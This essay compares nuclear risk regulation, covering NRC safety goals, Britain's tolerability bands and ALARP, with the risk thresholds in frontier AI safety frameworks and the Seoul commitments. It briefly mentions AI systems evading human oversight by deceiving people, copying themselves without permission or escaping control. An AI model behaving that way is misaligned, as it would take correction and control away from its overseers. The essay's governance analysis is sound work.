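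The advisory committee proposed the number in 1980 partly because nobody could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore also wanted a limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release of radiation. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, reached the same figure from the goal that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should occur only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. A hundred reactors, each with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, would have one such accident a century on average. Neither group derived the figure from a study of what the public would tolerate.

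Today the benchmark is mainly a convenient substitute for the health objectives, which are harder to calculate because they depend on the weather, the local population and evacuation. EPRI describes core damage frequency as a stand-in for the cancer objective. A second figure, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large release before people nearby can evacuate, stands in for the early-death objective, and both figures leave some margin.

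The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules. If plants that comply with the regulations meet the goals as a class, the regulations are probably adequate. An individual plant's licence depends on compliance with the detailed regulations. The commissioners wrote in 1990 that the goals were not for "specific licensing decisions" and that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. When staff propose a new safety requirement for existing plants, they use its estimated effect on core damage frequency to help decide whether the improvement is substantial enough to justify the cost.

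The separation is not complete. In guidance dating from the late 1990s, the NRC asks operators who want to change their licence terms to estimate the effect on core damage frequency. If a plant is already above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the change to reduce the risk or leave it the same. For advanced reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, the NRC endorsed guidance in 2020 under which each design is compared directly with the two health objectives.

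### How the figures entered the AI debate

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The next month, Siméon Campos, later the lead author of SaferAI's risk framework, argued that policies of this kind left out basic risk management. The policies listed dangerous capabilities but did not specify how likely a catastrophe could be before the company would stop. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a model at one of its safety levels could survive and replicate on its own. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

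He cited nuclear power as proof that an industry can quantify the risk of rare accidents it does not fully understand. He suggested that forecasters, risk managers and AI experts estimate the yearly chance that a hostile state steals a model, then the chance that the theft leads to a leak or a biological weapon, and publish the results. These estimates would form a simple event tree.

Campos also quoted a statement that the NRC requires reactor designs to meet a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000. That statement overstates the figure's legal force, since the commissioners wrote in 1990 that staff should not impose such benchmarks as requirements. They also applauded manufacturers' stricter goal of 1 in 100,000 for new designs but declined to adopt it. This weakens the claim that nuclear law contains a number AI law lacks, but Campos's main point still holds because the NRC did publish a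 numerical standard by which outsiders could judge its rules.

Campos himself raised a harder problem for his argument. He held that engineers can show a reactor's risk to be low because they understand how reactors work and fail, and that nobody understands AI models nearly as well. If so, any number for AI might be a guess. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reply that companies should publish the guess together with its uncertainty. A very wide range would honestly describe what the companies know and let others ask why they were going ahead. Defenders of scaling policies instead answered Campos by arguing that even weak voluntary commitments would make stronger regulation easier to pass later.

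In public talks and interviews, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared the failure rates expected of reactors with the far higher odds of human extinction that some leaders of AI companies have given. The two numbers measure different things. Core damage can lead to a public disaster but often doesn't, whereas extinction is the final outcome. At Three Mile Island, for example, the containment held back nearly all the radioactive material. If anything, comparing the odds of extinction with core damage frequency therefore favors the AI companies.

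Suppose a regulator applied the nuclear health objectives to AI, treating everyone on Earth as a neighbour of the industry and limiting each person's risk of death to 5 in 10 million per year. The chance of an event that killed everyone could then be no higher than that limit, which for eight billion people means an expected 4,000 deaths a year. Under this rule, that risk would count the same as 4,000 unconnected fatal accidents a year. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that needs a stricter limit.

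Before the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists considered whether the first atomic explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that AI companies should make a similar calculation before they release superintelligent systems. He and three students proposed that companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that such a system escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who, in the newspaper's account, approved the test after the odds of disaster came out slightly below one in three million. Tegmark's own estimate of the danger from highly advanced AI was 90%. The Trinity physicists could use known laws about how a hot gas gains and loses energy. No comparable theory predicts whether people can control a system more capable than themselves, so a Compton constant for AI would be much closer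 to a forecast than a physical calculation.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite Starr to argue that AI developers have taken over a decision about acceptable risk that belongs to the public. They point to his view that, in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. They present his upper bound and lower target for reactors as an example from the period when American institutions settled such questions through broad deliberation.

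The example doesn't fit the argument well. Starr's figures were his own proposal, made while he was at a utility-funded institute, and the NRC adopted different ones. He also wanted regulation to rely heavily on the industry's financial interest in protecting its plants, with the NRC adding requirements where that interest was not enough. The NRC's own goals would have been a better example for Khlaaf and West, since the commission spent six years on them, consulted critics as well as industry, and published drafts for comment.

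### Predicted and actual accidents

Reactors have melted down more often than a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would suggest, which is the most direct challenge to the nuclear precedent. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima together badly damaged five reactor cores. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of damaged cores at that rate was 1.5. If the failures were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 50.

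The accidents were not independent, because one tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, the total is three, and the record is much less surprising, with a chance of about 1 in 5. The American benchmark also never applied to Chernobyl's Soviet design or to Japan. The US fleet has had one such accident in some 4,500 reactor-years, compared with 0.45 expected under the benchmark. That accident happened before the NRC had any safety goals, and it led to extensive changes. The American record is compatible with the benchmark, but also with a true rate several times higher.

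This defence has a drawback. Fukushima counts as one accident because several reactors shared a cause that their designers had underestimated, and a benchmark set separately for each reactor does not capture such an event. Copies of an AI model share far more than neighbouring reactors do. A flaw in the model is present in every copy, so a failure rate for each copy would be a poor guide to the chance that many fail together.

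### The complaint that nuclear rules were too strict

Other critics consider nuclear regulation a poor model because it was too cautious. They argue that regulators focused on the deaths a reactor might cause and ignored those caused by the coal plants that ran in its place. The advisory committee's own figures support this concern. It estimated that pollution would kill between 10 and 200 people if a large reactor opened a year late and a coal plant supplied the power instead. An AI regulator that copied the NRC could similarly delay medical advances while guarding against accidents that would not have happened anyway.

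This criticism applies only weakly to the safety goals, which twice gave officials grounds to question excessive caution. In 1990 the commissioners noted that the plants they had sampled did better than the health objectives required, and that this might reflect excessive conservatism in the regulations. In 1993 the NRC gave up trying to define a "large release" of radiation for a proposed limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year, after staff found that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. If American regulation was too strict, the more likely causes are the detailed rules and the slow procedures around them.

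A regulator can weigh a reactor accident against deaths from coal pollution partly because both harms have limits. Collman and colleagues argue that frontier AI's possible harm has no known limit, which makes the consequences of too little caution much harder to compare with those of too much.

### Changes to the American rules since 2025

The US government has since sided with those who found the rules too strict. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the costs and told it to license reactors faster. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), a September report, describes a proposal to relax outdated requirements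 and make more use of risk estimates for both existing and new plants.

Relying more on risk estimates would give the probabilistic side of nuclear regulation more weight than it had when the commissioners wrote the 1990 guidance. While the NRC was drafting Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) described the difficulty of establishing adequate protection without the many detailed requirements behind the existing plants' safety record. Errors in risk estimates matter more when those requirements are absent.

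Under a final rule of October 2026, the NRC will let companies support a commercial application with results from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Applicants must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

In November 2026 the NRC also announced a rule that narrows the work of the advisory committee that had drafted the first trial goals. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. Anyone who cites American nuclear practice as a model of independent expert review for AI now has to specify whether they mean the practice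 before or after this rule.

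## The UK tolerability of risk doctrine and ALARP

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires almost all British employers, including reactor operators, to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act sets no numerical limit for this duty, which engineers usually call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, treats the two expressions as the same test.

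The test predates the Act and comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The court said the risk must be weighed against the "sacrifice, whether in money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer therefore bears the burden of proof and must take a precaution even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

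### The three bands

The 1949 test determines when an employer may stop adding precautions, but not whether an activity is too dangerous for a government to allow at all. The latter was a central question at the Sizewell B inquiry. Layfield, who led the inquiry, wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, and in 1988 HSE published the guidelines he had asked for. Michael Barnes examined them at the next inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, and HSE then issued a revised edition, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry, which most respondents to its consultation welcomed.

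In HSE's scheme, risks in the top band are intolerable, and no operator can justify them in ordinary circumstances. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if the operator has reduced it to ALARP. Risks in the lowest band, which HSE calls "broadly acceptable", are so small that the regulator normally asks for no further action.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Worker | Member of the public |
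|---|---|---|
| Intolerable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Benchmark for new nuclear power stations (1992) | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

Like Starr, HSE chose its figures by looking at risks people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home. Barnes had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new reactors, since designers could achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit for large industrial plants.

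These boundaries are policy, and ONR points out that no British law requires a risk to be tolerable. The legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three bands. Apart from some radiation dose limits, ONR's numerical targets guide its inspectors and do not bind operators. A plant above the upper boundary may keep running for a time if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk quickly. Some nuclear stores are in this position because their operators cannot remove the hazard by shutting them down.

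### Why "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable"

In HSE's terms, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is, while tolerating it means living with it only in the confidence that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can. A risk of 1 in 20,000 to a factory's neighbours may therefore be tolerable this year but not next year if a cheap new safeguard comes onto the market.

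This distinction is easy to lose when another field uses the terms. Koessler and colleagues, for example, list "tolerability limit" as another name for a limit on acceptable risk. The Seoul commitments use the word "intolerable", which may not have come from HSE. A company that keeps a model below an "intolerable" threshold has shown only that the risk is not in HSE's top band. A British inspector would then ask what else the company could reasonably do to reduce the risk.

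### Limits on large accidents

In 1992 HSE had two main reference points for societal risk. After safety improvements, the installations at Canvey Island had about a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The specification for the Thames Barrier required the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 per year was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it had little choice, and that society might reasonably demand a lower chance when it did have a choice, as with nuclear power.

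HSE's 2001 criterion keeps the Canvey frequency but applies it to accidents that kill 50 or more people. If all 1,500 Canvey casualties were deaths, the newer criterion is 30 times stricter, measured along the sloping line HSE later drew through it. The gap is smaller if some of the casualties were injuries.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) set a target of less than 1 in 100,000 for the yearly chance of accidents at a nuclear site causing 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual. This is ten times stricter than HSE's line, which would allow 1 in 10,000 for the same number of deaths. ONR generally stops pressing for improvements once the chance is below 1 in 10 million. It counts only deaths in the UK and within a hundred years. A version of the target for AI would have to include at least deaths outside the UK, since a pandemic or a large cyberattack would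 cross borders.

The slope of the line is also a choice, and it matters most for very large accidents. HSE's line cuts the permitted frequency to a tenth for every tenfold increase in deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule, which Koessler and colleagues cite as an example of aversion to large accidents, cuts it to a hundredth. At 10,000 deaths, HSE's line allows a frequency of 1 in a million per year, and the Dutch rule allows 1 in 100 billion.

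In 1988 HSE suggested that a whole programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant. It thought a limit for the whole programme was difficult or impossible to set, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty setting a limit for the whole industry, but a limit for each company lets the total risk grow as more companies enter.

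### An ALARP decision worked through

Suppose that the only serious accident possible at a chemical store is a release that would kill all 40 people who live beside it, and that the chance of this is 1 in 20,000 per year. Each resident's risk is then half the maximum tolerable level. The operator could fit an automatic shut-off system that costs £500,000, lasts 25 years and cuts the yearly chance of a release to 1 in 100,000. The calculation values preventing a death at £2 million, excludes injuries and property damage, and does not discount future benefits.

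| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in accident frequency | 1/20,000 − 1/100,000 | 4 in 100,000 per year |
| Expected deaths averted | 0.00004 × 40 people × 25 years | 0.04 |
| Value of the safety benefit | 0.04 × £2 million | £80,000 |
| Most the operator must spend, with a disproportion factor of 10 | £80,000 × 10 | £800,000 |

The system costs 6.25 times the value of its safety benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but under ALARP the operator can refuse to fit it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion, and ONR has no formula for it. ONR starts from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry that suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. At that factor the operator must fit the system, while at a factor of 3 it would have to spend at most £240,000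 and could refuse.

HSE expects operators to spend proportionately more the closer a risk is to the intolerable boundary, so this operator would struggle to justify a factor as low as 3. But HSE has not fixed the factor either. An HSE note for inspectors, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, which HSE has since replaced, said that the disproportion "must always be gross" without defining "gross".

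The duty has a limit. Once the shut-off system is in place, the remaining risk over 25 years is 0.01 expected deaths, valued at £20,000. A second system that eliminated this risk for £300,000 would cost 15 times its benefit, so the operator could decline to buy it.

Many operators never need such a calculation. ONR expects them to begin with "relevant good practice", the standards it recognises as satisfying the law. If similar stores normally have automatic shut-off and ONR recognises it as good practice, this one should have it too, unless the operator can prove gross disproportion.

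### The "per plant-year" figure

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave Britain's nuclear limits for a member of the public as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year, citing the 2020 revision of ONR's safety assessment principles. Ziosi and colleagues, who took the aviation example from that paper, also stated the British limits per plant-year in 2026.

Both numbers are in ONR's principles, but with a different unit. They belong to Target 7, which covers the "individual risk of death to a person off the site" from accidents. ONR compares this target with the total annual accident risk from all the facilities on a site, so the correct unit is one person's chance of death per year from one site. At a site with two reactors, a limit per plant-year would allow a neighbour twice the risk that ONR's target does.

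The error grows if a reader takes "per plant-year" to mean the chance that a plant kills anyone. If 1,000 people live near a site and each has a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by it per year, the expected toll is one death every ten years. Under the mistaken reading, a fatal accident would be allowed only once in 10,000 years. ONR's separate target for accidents with 100 or more deaths could rule the site out, but Target 7 alone would not.

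Some safety specialists misread such limits too, as AI researchers do. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes specialists who confuse individual risk with societal risk, or a limit for a whole site with a limit for a single accident scenario.

The choice of unit would make a practical difference to an AI rule. The closest equivalent of Target 7 would cap one person's yearly risk from everything a company operates. A limit "per plant-year" would more naturally become a limit per model per year, so the company would get a new allowance with every model it released.

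### Two stacked limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues also describe how AI developers could use two risk limits. Above the upper limit, a developer would not go ahead under any circumstances. Between the two, it could go ahead after taking specified measures, such as reducing the risk as far as possible, gathering more information, or notifying its board or a regulator. Below the lower limit, it would need to do nothing further. ALARP is only one possible rule for the middle band, and some alternatives do not require putting a monetary value on a life. Koessler and colleagues do not recommend letting such limits alone decide a release, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. For now, they recommend using the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds.

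The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, would not apply the scheme to much of what AI safety policies cover. It excludes security because an "intelligent adversary" plans his actions, so their probability can't be estimated the way engineers estimate many accident risks. ONR instead judges security risks qualitatively, based on the government's threat assessment, the target's attractiveness and vulnerability, and the possible consequences. Stealing a model's weights and using a model to build a weapon both involve such an adversary. A model that deliberately tried to evade its developer's controls might be one too. The bands are better suited to accidents, such as a fault in a model that helps run a power grid.

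### Criticisms and the 2025 review

Critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation. Koessler and colleagues cite two such criticisms, one by the engineer Robert Melchers and one in a 2020 paper on the medical use of ALARA, a closely related rule for radiation doses.

The charge of vagueness is fair, since the operator of the chemical store can't know in advance whether 6.25 is "gross". ONR reduces the problem by relying on good practice, but this would help less with AI, because frontier AI developers have written many of their own safety practices since 2023, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of national and international standards. ONR accepts an industry's practice only after judging that it satisfies the law, and an AI regulator that skipped this step would let the companies set their own legal minimum.

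The charge that ALARP hinders innovation is weaker. ALARP sets a goal and lets the operator choose the means, so a company can replace an old safeguard with a new one that works as well. Detailed design rules would restrict innovation more. But a developer with a really new product has little established practice to rely on, so it must do more to show that it has reduced risk enough.

The British government has acted on the complaint that ALARP leads to excessive caution. In April 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation. In an interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) said that many of the people it consulted wanted to re-evaluate how ALARP was applied. It found that operators and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a way that encouraged risk aversion, discouraged challenge and added cost and delay. Adelard's *Nuclear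 regulations in transition*, a response from a specialist in nuclear control systems, granted that the interim report made some valid points.

The final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), followed in November. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define a national standard for the tolerability of risk as a benchmark for applying ALARP. The recommendations also concern the gross-disproportion test, which the UK's highest court examined in 2011. The test is part of general safety law, and Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects important effects well beyond the nuclear industry.

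The Treasury has since said that the government is acting on all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). ONR's current limits may therefore change while writers on AI risk are still citing them.

The original doctrine gives some support for moving the decision to ministers. HSE wrote in 1992 that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. The Seoul commitments leave the equivalent decision about AI to each company. Ministers are more accountable than companies, but they can also have an interest in a lenient standard, and the purpose of this review was to get reactors built faster and more cheaply.

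### When the cost of a safeguard is losing a race

An AI developer may object that the main drawback of an extra safeguard is delay, because a competitor will release its model first. The 1949 test can include this delay, since it counts both time and money as part of the sacrifice. How much the objection matters depends on whether the risk is above or below the upper limit.

Cost does not justify exceeding the limit. HSE wrote that for the more serious risks employers must meet certain basic requirements even if this puts them out of business. A developer can remove the risk from its own model by not releasing it, whereas the operator of a nuclear store can't remove the danger by stopping, because it comes from material already inside the store. The two cases differ even if, as a developer might argue, its rivals would carry on and the danger would remain.

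Below the limit, ALARP would require a developer to spend very little on reducing risk. Suppose a model could cause a disaster with 10,000 deaths, and the yearly chance is exactly on HSE's line, at 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year, worth £20,000 at £2 million each. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most £200,000 a year to eliminate the risk. This maximum is the same for a disaster of any size, because HSE's line lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths.

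Delaying a major release by a month could easily cost a leading company hundreds of times as much, so a calculation of this kind would almost never require it. HSE recognised that counting deaths leaves out other harms from a disaster, such as economic loss, political disruption and people's special aversion to mass deaths, but it had no reliable way to measure the total. Unless a regulator weighted these harms very heavily, nearly all the protection against an AI catastrophe would have to come from the upper limit rather than ALARP.

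Developers also make a less self-interested version of the argument, that a delay would increase the danger to everyone by letting a less careful company take the lead. ONR recognises that stopping work at one site can raise the risk at another, and calls this a "strategic factor". Inspectors first decide whether the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, counting only what is within its control. They consider strategic factors only after that. If an AI regulator did the same, a company could ask for permission to proceed because its rivals were worse, but it could not use that argument to claim that its own risk was ALARP.

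A common legal duty also reduces the pressure to race, because competitors have to take the same precautions. However, it does so only where the law applies, and frontier developers compete across borders. Under a voluntary policy, the company decides for itself whether it has done enough and whether its rivals are worse.

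## "Intolerable" risk in the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, promising to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Britain and South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, announced the signatories. The second numbered paragraph of the commitments uses the word "intolerable", a term familiar to people who have worked under British safety regulation.

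### What the companies signed

Under that paragraph, which appears in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, each company has to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system ...". This sentence doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable, but the rest of the paragraph leaves the decision to the company. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It should also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which its models would pose an intolerable risk.

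A note to the text allows a company to define a threshold using model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other risk factors. A company can therefore set its threshold for intolerable risk without estimating any risk. The only other condition is that it must be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. This favours thresholds based on capabilities, which are easier to test than risks.

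In the fourth paragraph, each company promises to continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below them. The companies also reserve the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. A company whose model reached a threshold could therefore hold the model back or, since nothing in the commitments forbids it, raise the threshold and explain why.

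### What the ministers signed

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed a separate statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints. The ministers wrote of thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", and did not use the word "intolerable".

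In the companies' commitments, the threshold is the point at which an already severe risk becomes intolerable, whereas in the ministers' statement it is the point at which a risk becomes severe. "Severe" describes how bad the harm would be, and "intolerable" adds the judgment that nobody should run the risk. A regulator could use the ministers' threshold to decide which models to watch, but would need something like the companies' threshold to decide which models to forbid.

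The ministers gave two examples of severe risk and attached no probability to either. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

### The case for a British origin

As co-host, Britain could have supplied the word "intolerable", which HSE had used for its top band of risk for more than thirty years. But the word is also ordinary English, so its use in the commitments may not come from HSE.

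The best documentary evidence for a link is *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which Britain's technology department published on 27 October 2023, just before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. It collects practices that AI companies were already following or that researchers had proposed. The department presented these as a menu and said that it was not government policy.

Much of the Seoul text resembles advice in this paper. Officials suggested that a developer set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, reassess the remaining risk afterwards, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold without the mitigations in place. Some of their advice went further than the commitments companies later signed. They wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. They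 also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a developer would act before a model overshot the important ones.

In the paper, officials also described risk acceptance criteria as "standard in many other contexts" and gave the example of accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the central phrase of British safety law. The paper therefore proves that the British government had the ALARP test in mind for frontier AI seven months before Seoul. But officials mentioned it as one option among others, cited no source for it and did not name an industry that uses it.

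The UK Government thanked several research institutes and academics for contributing. HSE is not on the list, but neither is any other regulator or government department, so its absence is only weak evidence that it wasn't consulted. The list includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Koessler and colleagues wrote the paper on risk thresholds that cites Britain's nuclear limits. The paper came out a month after Seoul, so officials were in touch with an institute whose researchers knew the older doctrine by then, if not earlier.

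The vocabulary counts against the Seoul commitments having taken the doctrine directly from the 2023 paper. The paper's chapter on thresholds refers to "acceptable" and "unacceptable" risk but never to tolerable or intolerable risk, although HSE distinguishes carefully between accepting a risk and tolerating it. The paper does include ALARP, which the commitments omit, so if the doctrine reached Seoul through this paper, someone must have dropped ALARP and added "intolerable".

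The ministers' choice of "severe" is weak evidence in the same direction. If British officials had regarded "intolerable" as a technical term worth adopting internationally, they would have had a reason to put it in both texts. But 28 parties had to agree on the ministers' statement, and they may have rejected a stronger word.

### A rival origin in arms control

Jackson and colleagues instead trace the idea of intolerable AI risk to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Under the rules against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, some risks are intolerable in every case, so states prohibit them instead of managing them. Jackson and colleagues also cite the oversight of dangerous life sciences research as a source, and they see the two Seoul texts as the beginning of such efforts in AI.

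The texts partly support this account. The ministers named the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction, and the companies agreed that their thresholds should align with their home governments' international agreements. Neither text mentions a safety regulator. But the ministers cited the treaties to affirm that states must keep obeying them, and did not derive any threshold from them.

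The commitments are structured differently from arms control. They allow a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities once its safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, whereas a state may not keep nerve gas for use as a weapon, however securely it is stored. The commitments are closer to HSE's approach, which lets an operator reduce a risk to below the intolerable band. Jackson and colleagues do not name anyone involved in the drafting who had the weapons treaties in mind, so their account also rests on resemblance.

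The link between Seoul's "intolerable" and HSE's is therefore graded as a resemblance, and its only documented element is the 2023 paper's mention of ALARP. A drafter's statement that HSE's scheme was the model would change that grading, but later uses of the word in AI policy can't, because they could have taken it from the Seoul texts. For example, the 2025 recommendations by Raman and colleagues have "intolerable risk" in their title and cite both texts.

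AI companies have not adopted HSE's distinction since then either. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety frameworks as keeping risks "within tolerable levels". Anthropic's policy refers to "acceptable levels", and METR uses much the same phrase for company policies in general. None of them appears to distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable".

### One line instead of three bands

Whatever the origin of the word, the commitments lack most of the scheme to which it belongs in Britain.

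| | HSE's doctrine | Companies' commitments | Ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Two, separating three bands | One for each risk | One, where risk becomes severe |
| Who sets them | The regulator, after consultation | Each company, with outside input | Governments, with companies and others |
| Above the upper boundary | No operation in ordinary circumstances | Reduce the risk, or do not develop or deploy | Not specified |
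| Just below it | Keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Stay below it | Not specified |

The bottom row makes the most practical difference. Suppose a company sets its threshold for intolerable risk at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. It estimates the chance at 1 in 12,000 with its current safeguards, and its engineers then find a cheap filter that would cut it to 1 in 50,000. ALARP would require the company to install the filter, because the cost is small compared with the benefit. The Seoul commitments would not, because the estimated risk is already below the threshold. In the fifth paragraph, companies commit to keep investing in better mitigations, but to add more only "as needed" to stay below their thresholds.

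The commitments also allow each company to set a different threshold. A company that tolerates a 1 in 100 risk and one that insists on 1 in a million could both comply. Because both must publish an explanation, outsiders can compare them and criticise the laxer one, but no regulator can make it change. British operators, by contrast, have a legal duty to reduce risk whether it is above or below HSE's limit.

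### What the companies published

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR leaves IBM and Samsung out of the twelve because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among those without a framework.

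The promise to stop that companies made in Seoul covers both development and deployment, but METR found conditions for halting both in only six of the twelve published policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

Most of the policies are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the company adds certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Google DeepMind's critical levels are those at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", which is closer to the ministers' wording than to the wording Google signed. Amazon will not release a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment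 for models above the lower of its two levels, and also during development for those above the higher one.

Meta's policy comes closer to the Seoul formula. The company identifies catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry one out. If so, and if Meta can't mitigate the risk, it will stop development. Even this test sets no minimum likelihood for the catastrophe. The result also depends on what else is available, because if a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's would no longer uniquely enable the attack.

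None of the general threshold definitions that METR quotes contains a probability of harm. Companies that use numbers mostly apply them to other measures. METR notes that xAI and Magic, for example, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. A score on such a test can trigger a safeguard.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI got partial credit for defining severe harm and for describing, under its higher threshold, scenarios that it implicitly treats as unacceptable. But it did not explicitly connect the definition to its capability thresholds, and the definition's "thousands of people" could mean two thousand or nine hundred thousand. The assessors wanted a maximum risk for each type of danger, ideally with a probability and a severity, kept separate from the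 capabilities that trigger safeguards.

Capability thresholds comply with the commitments, since the note on definitions expressly allows them. The public can learn from these policies which abilities worry a company, but not what level of risk it considers "intolerable", such as what chance of a thousand deaths would be too high.

*IAPS's Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, with the 2023 British paper. It recommended basing thresholds on the tolerances for societal risk established in other industries. In the literature it surveyed, the maximum tolerable frequency of an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. Limits for "broadly acceptable" risk were generally a hundred times lower. The institute thought that Anthropic's thresholds probably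 exceeded these ranges.

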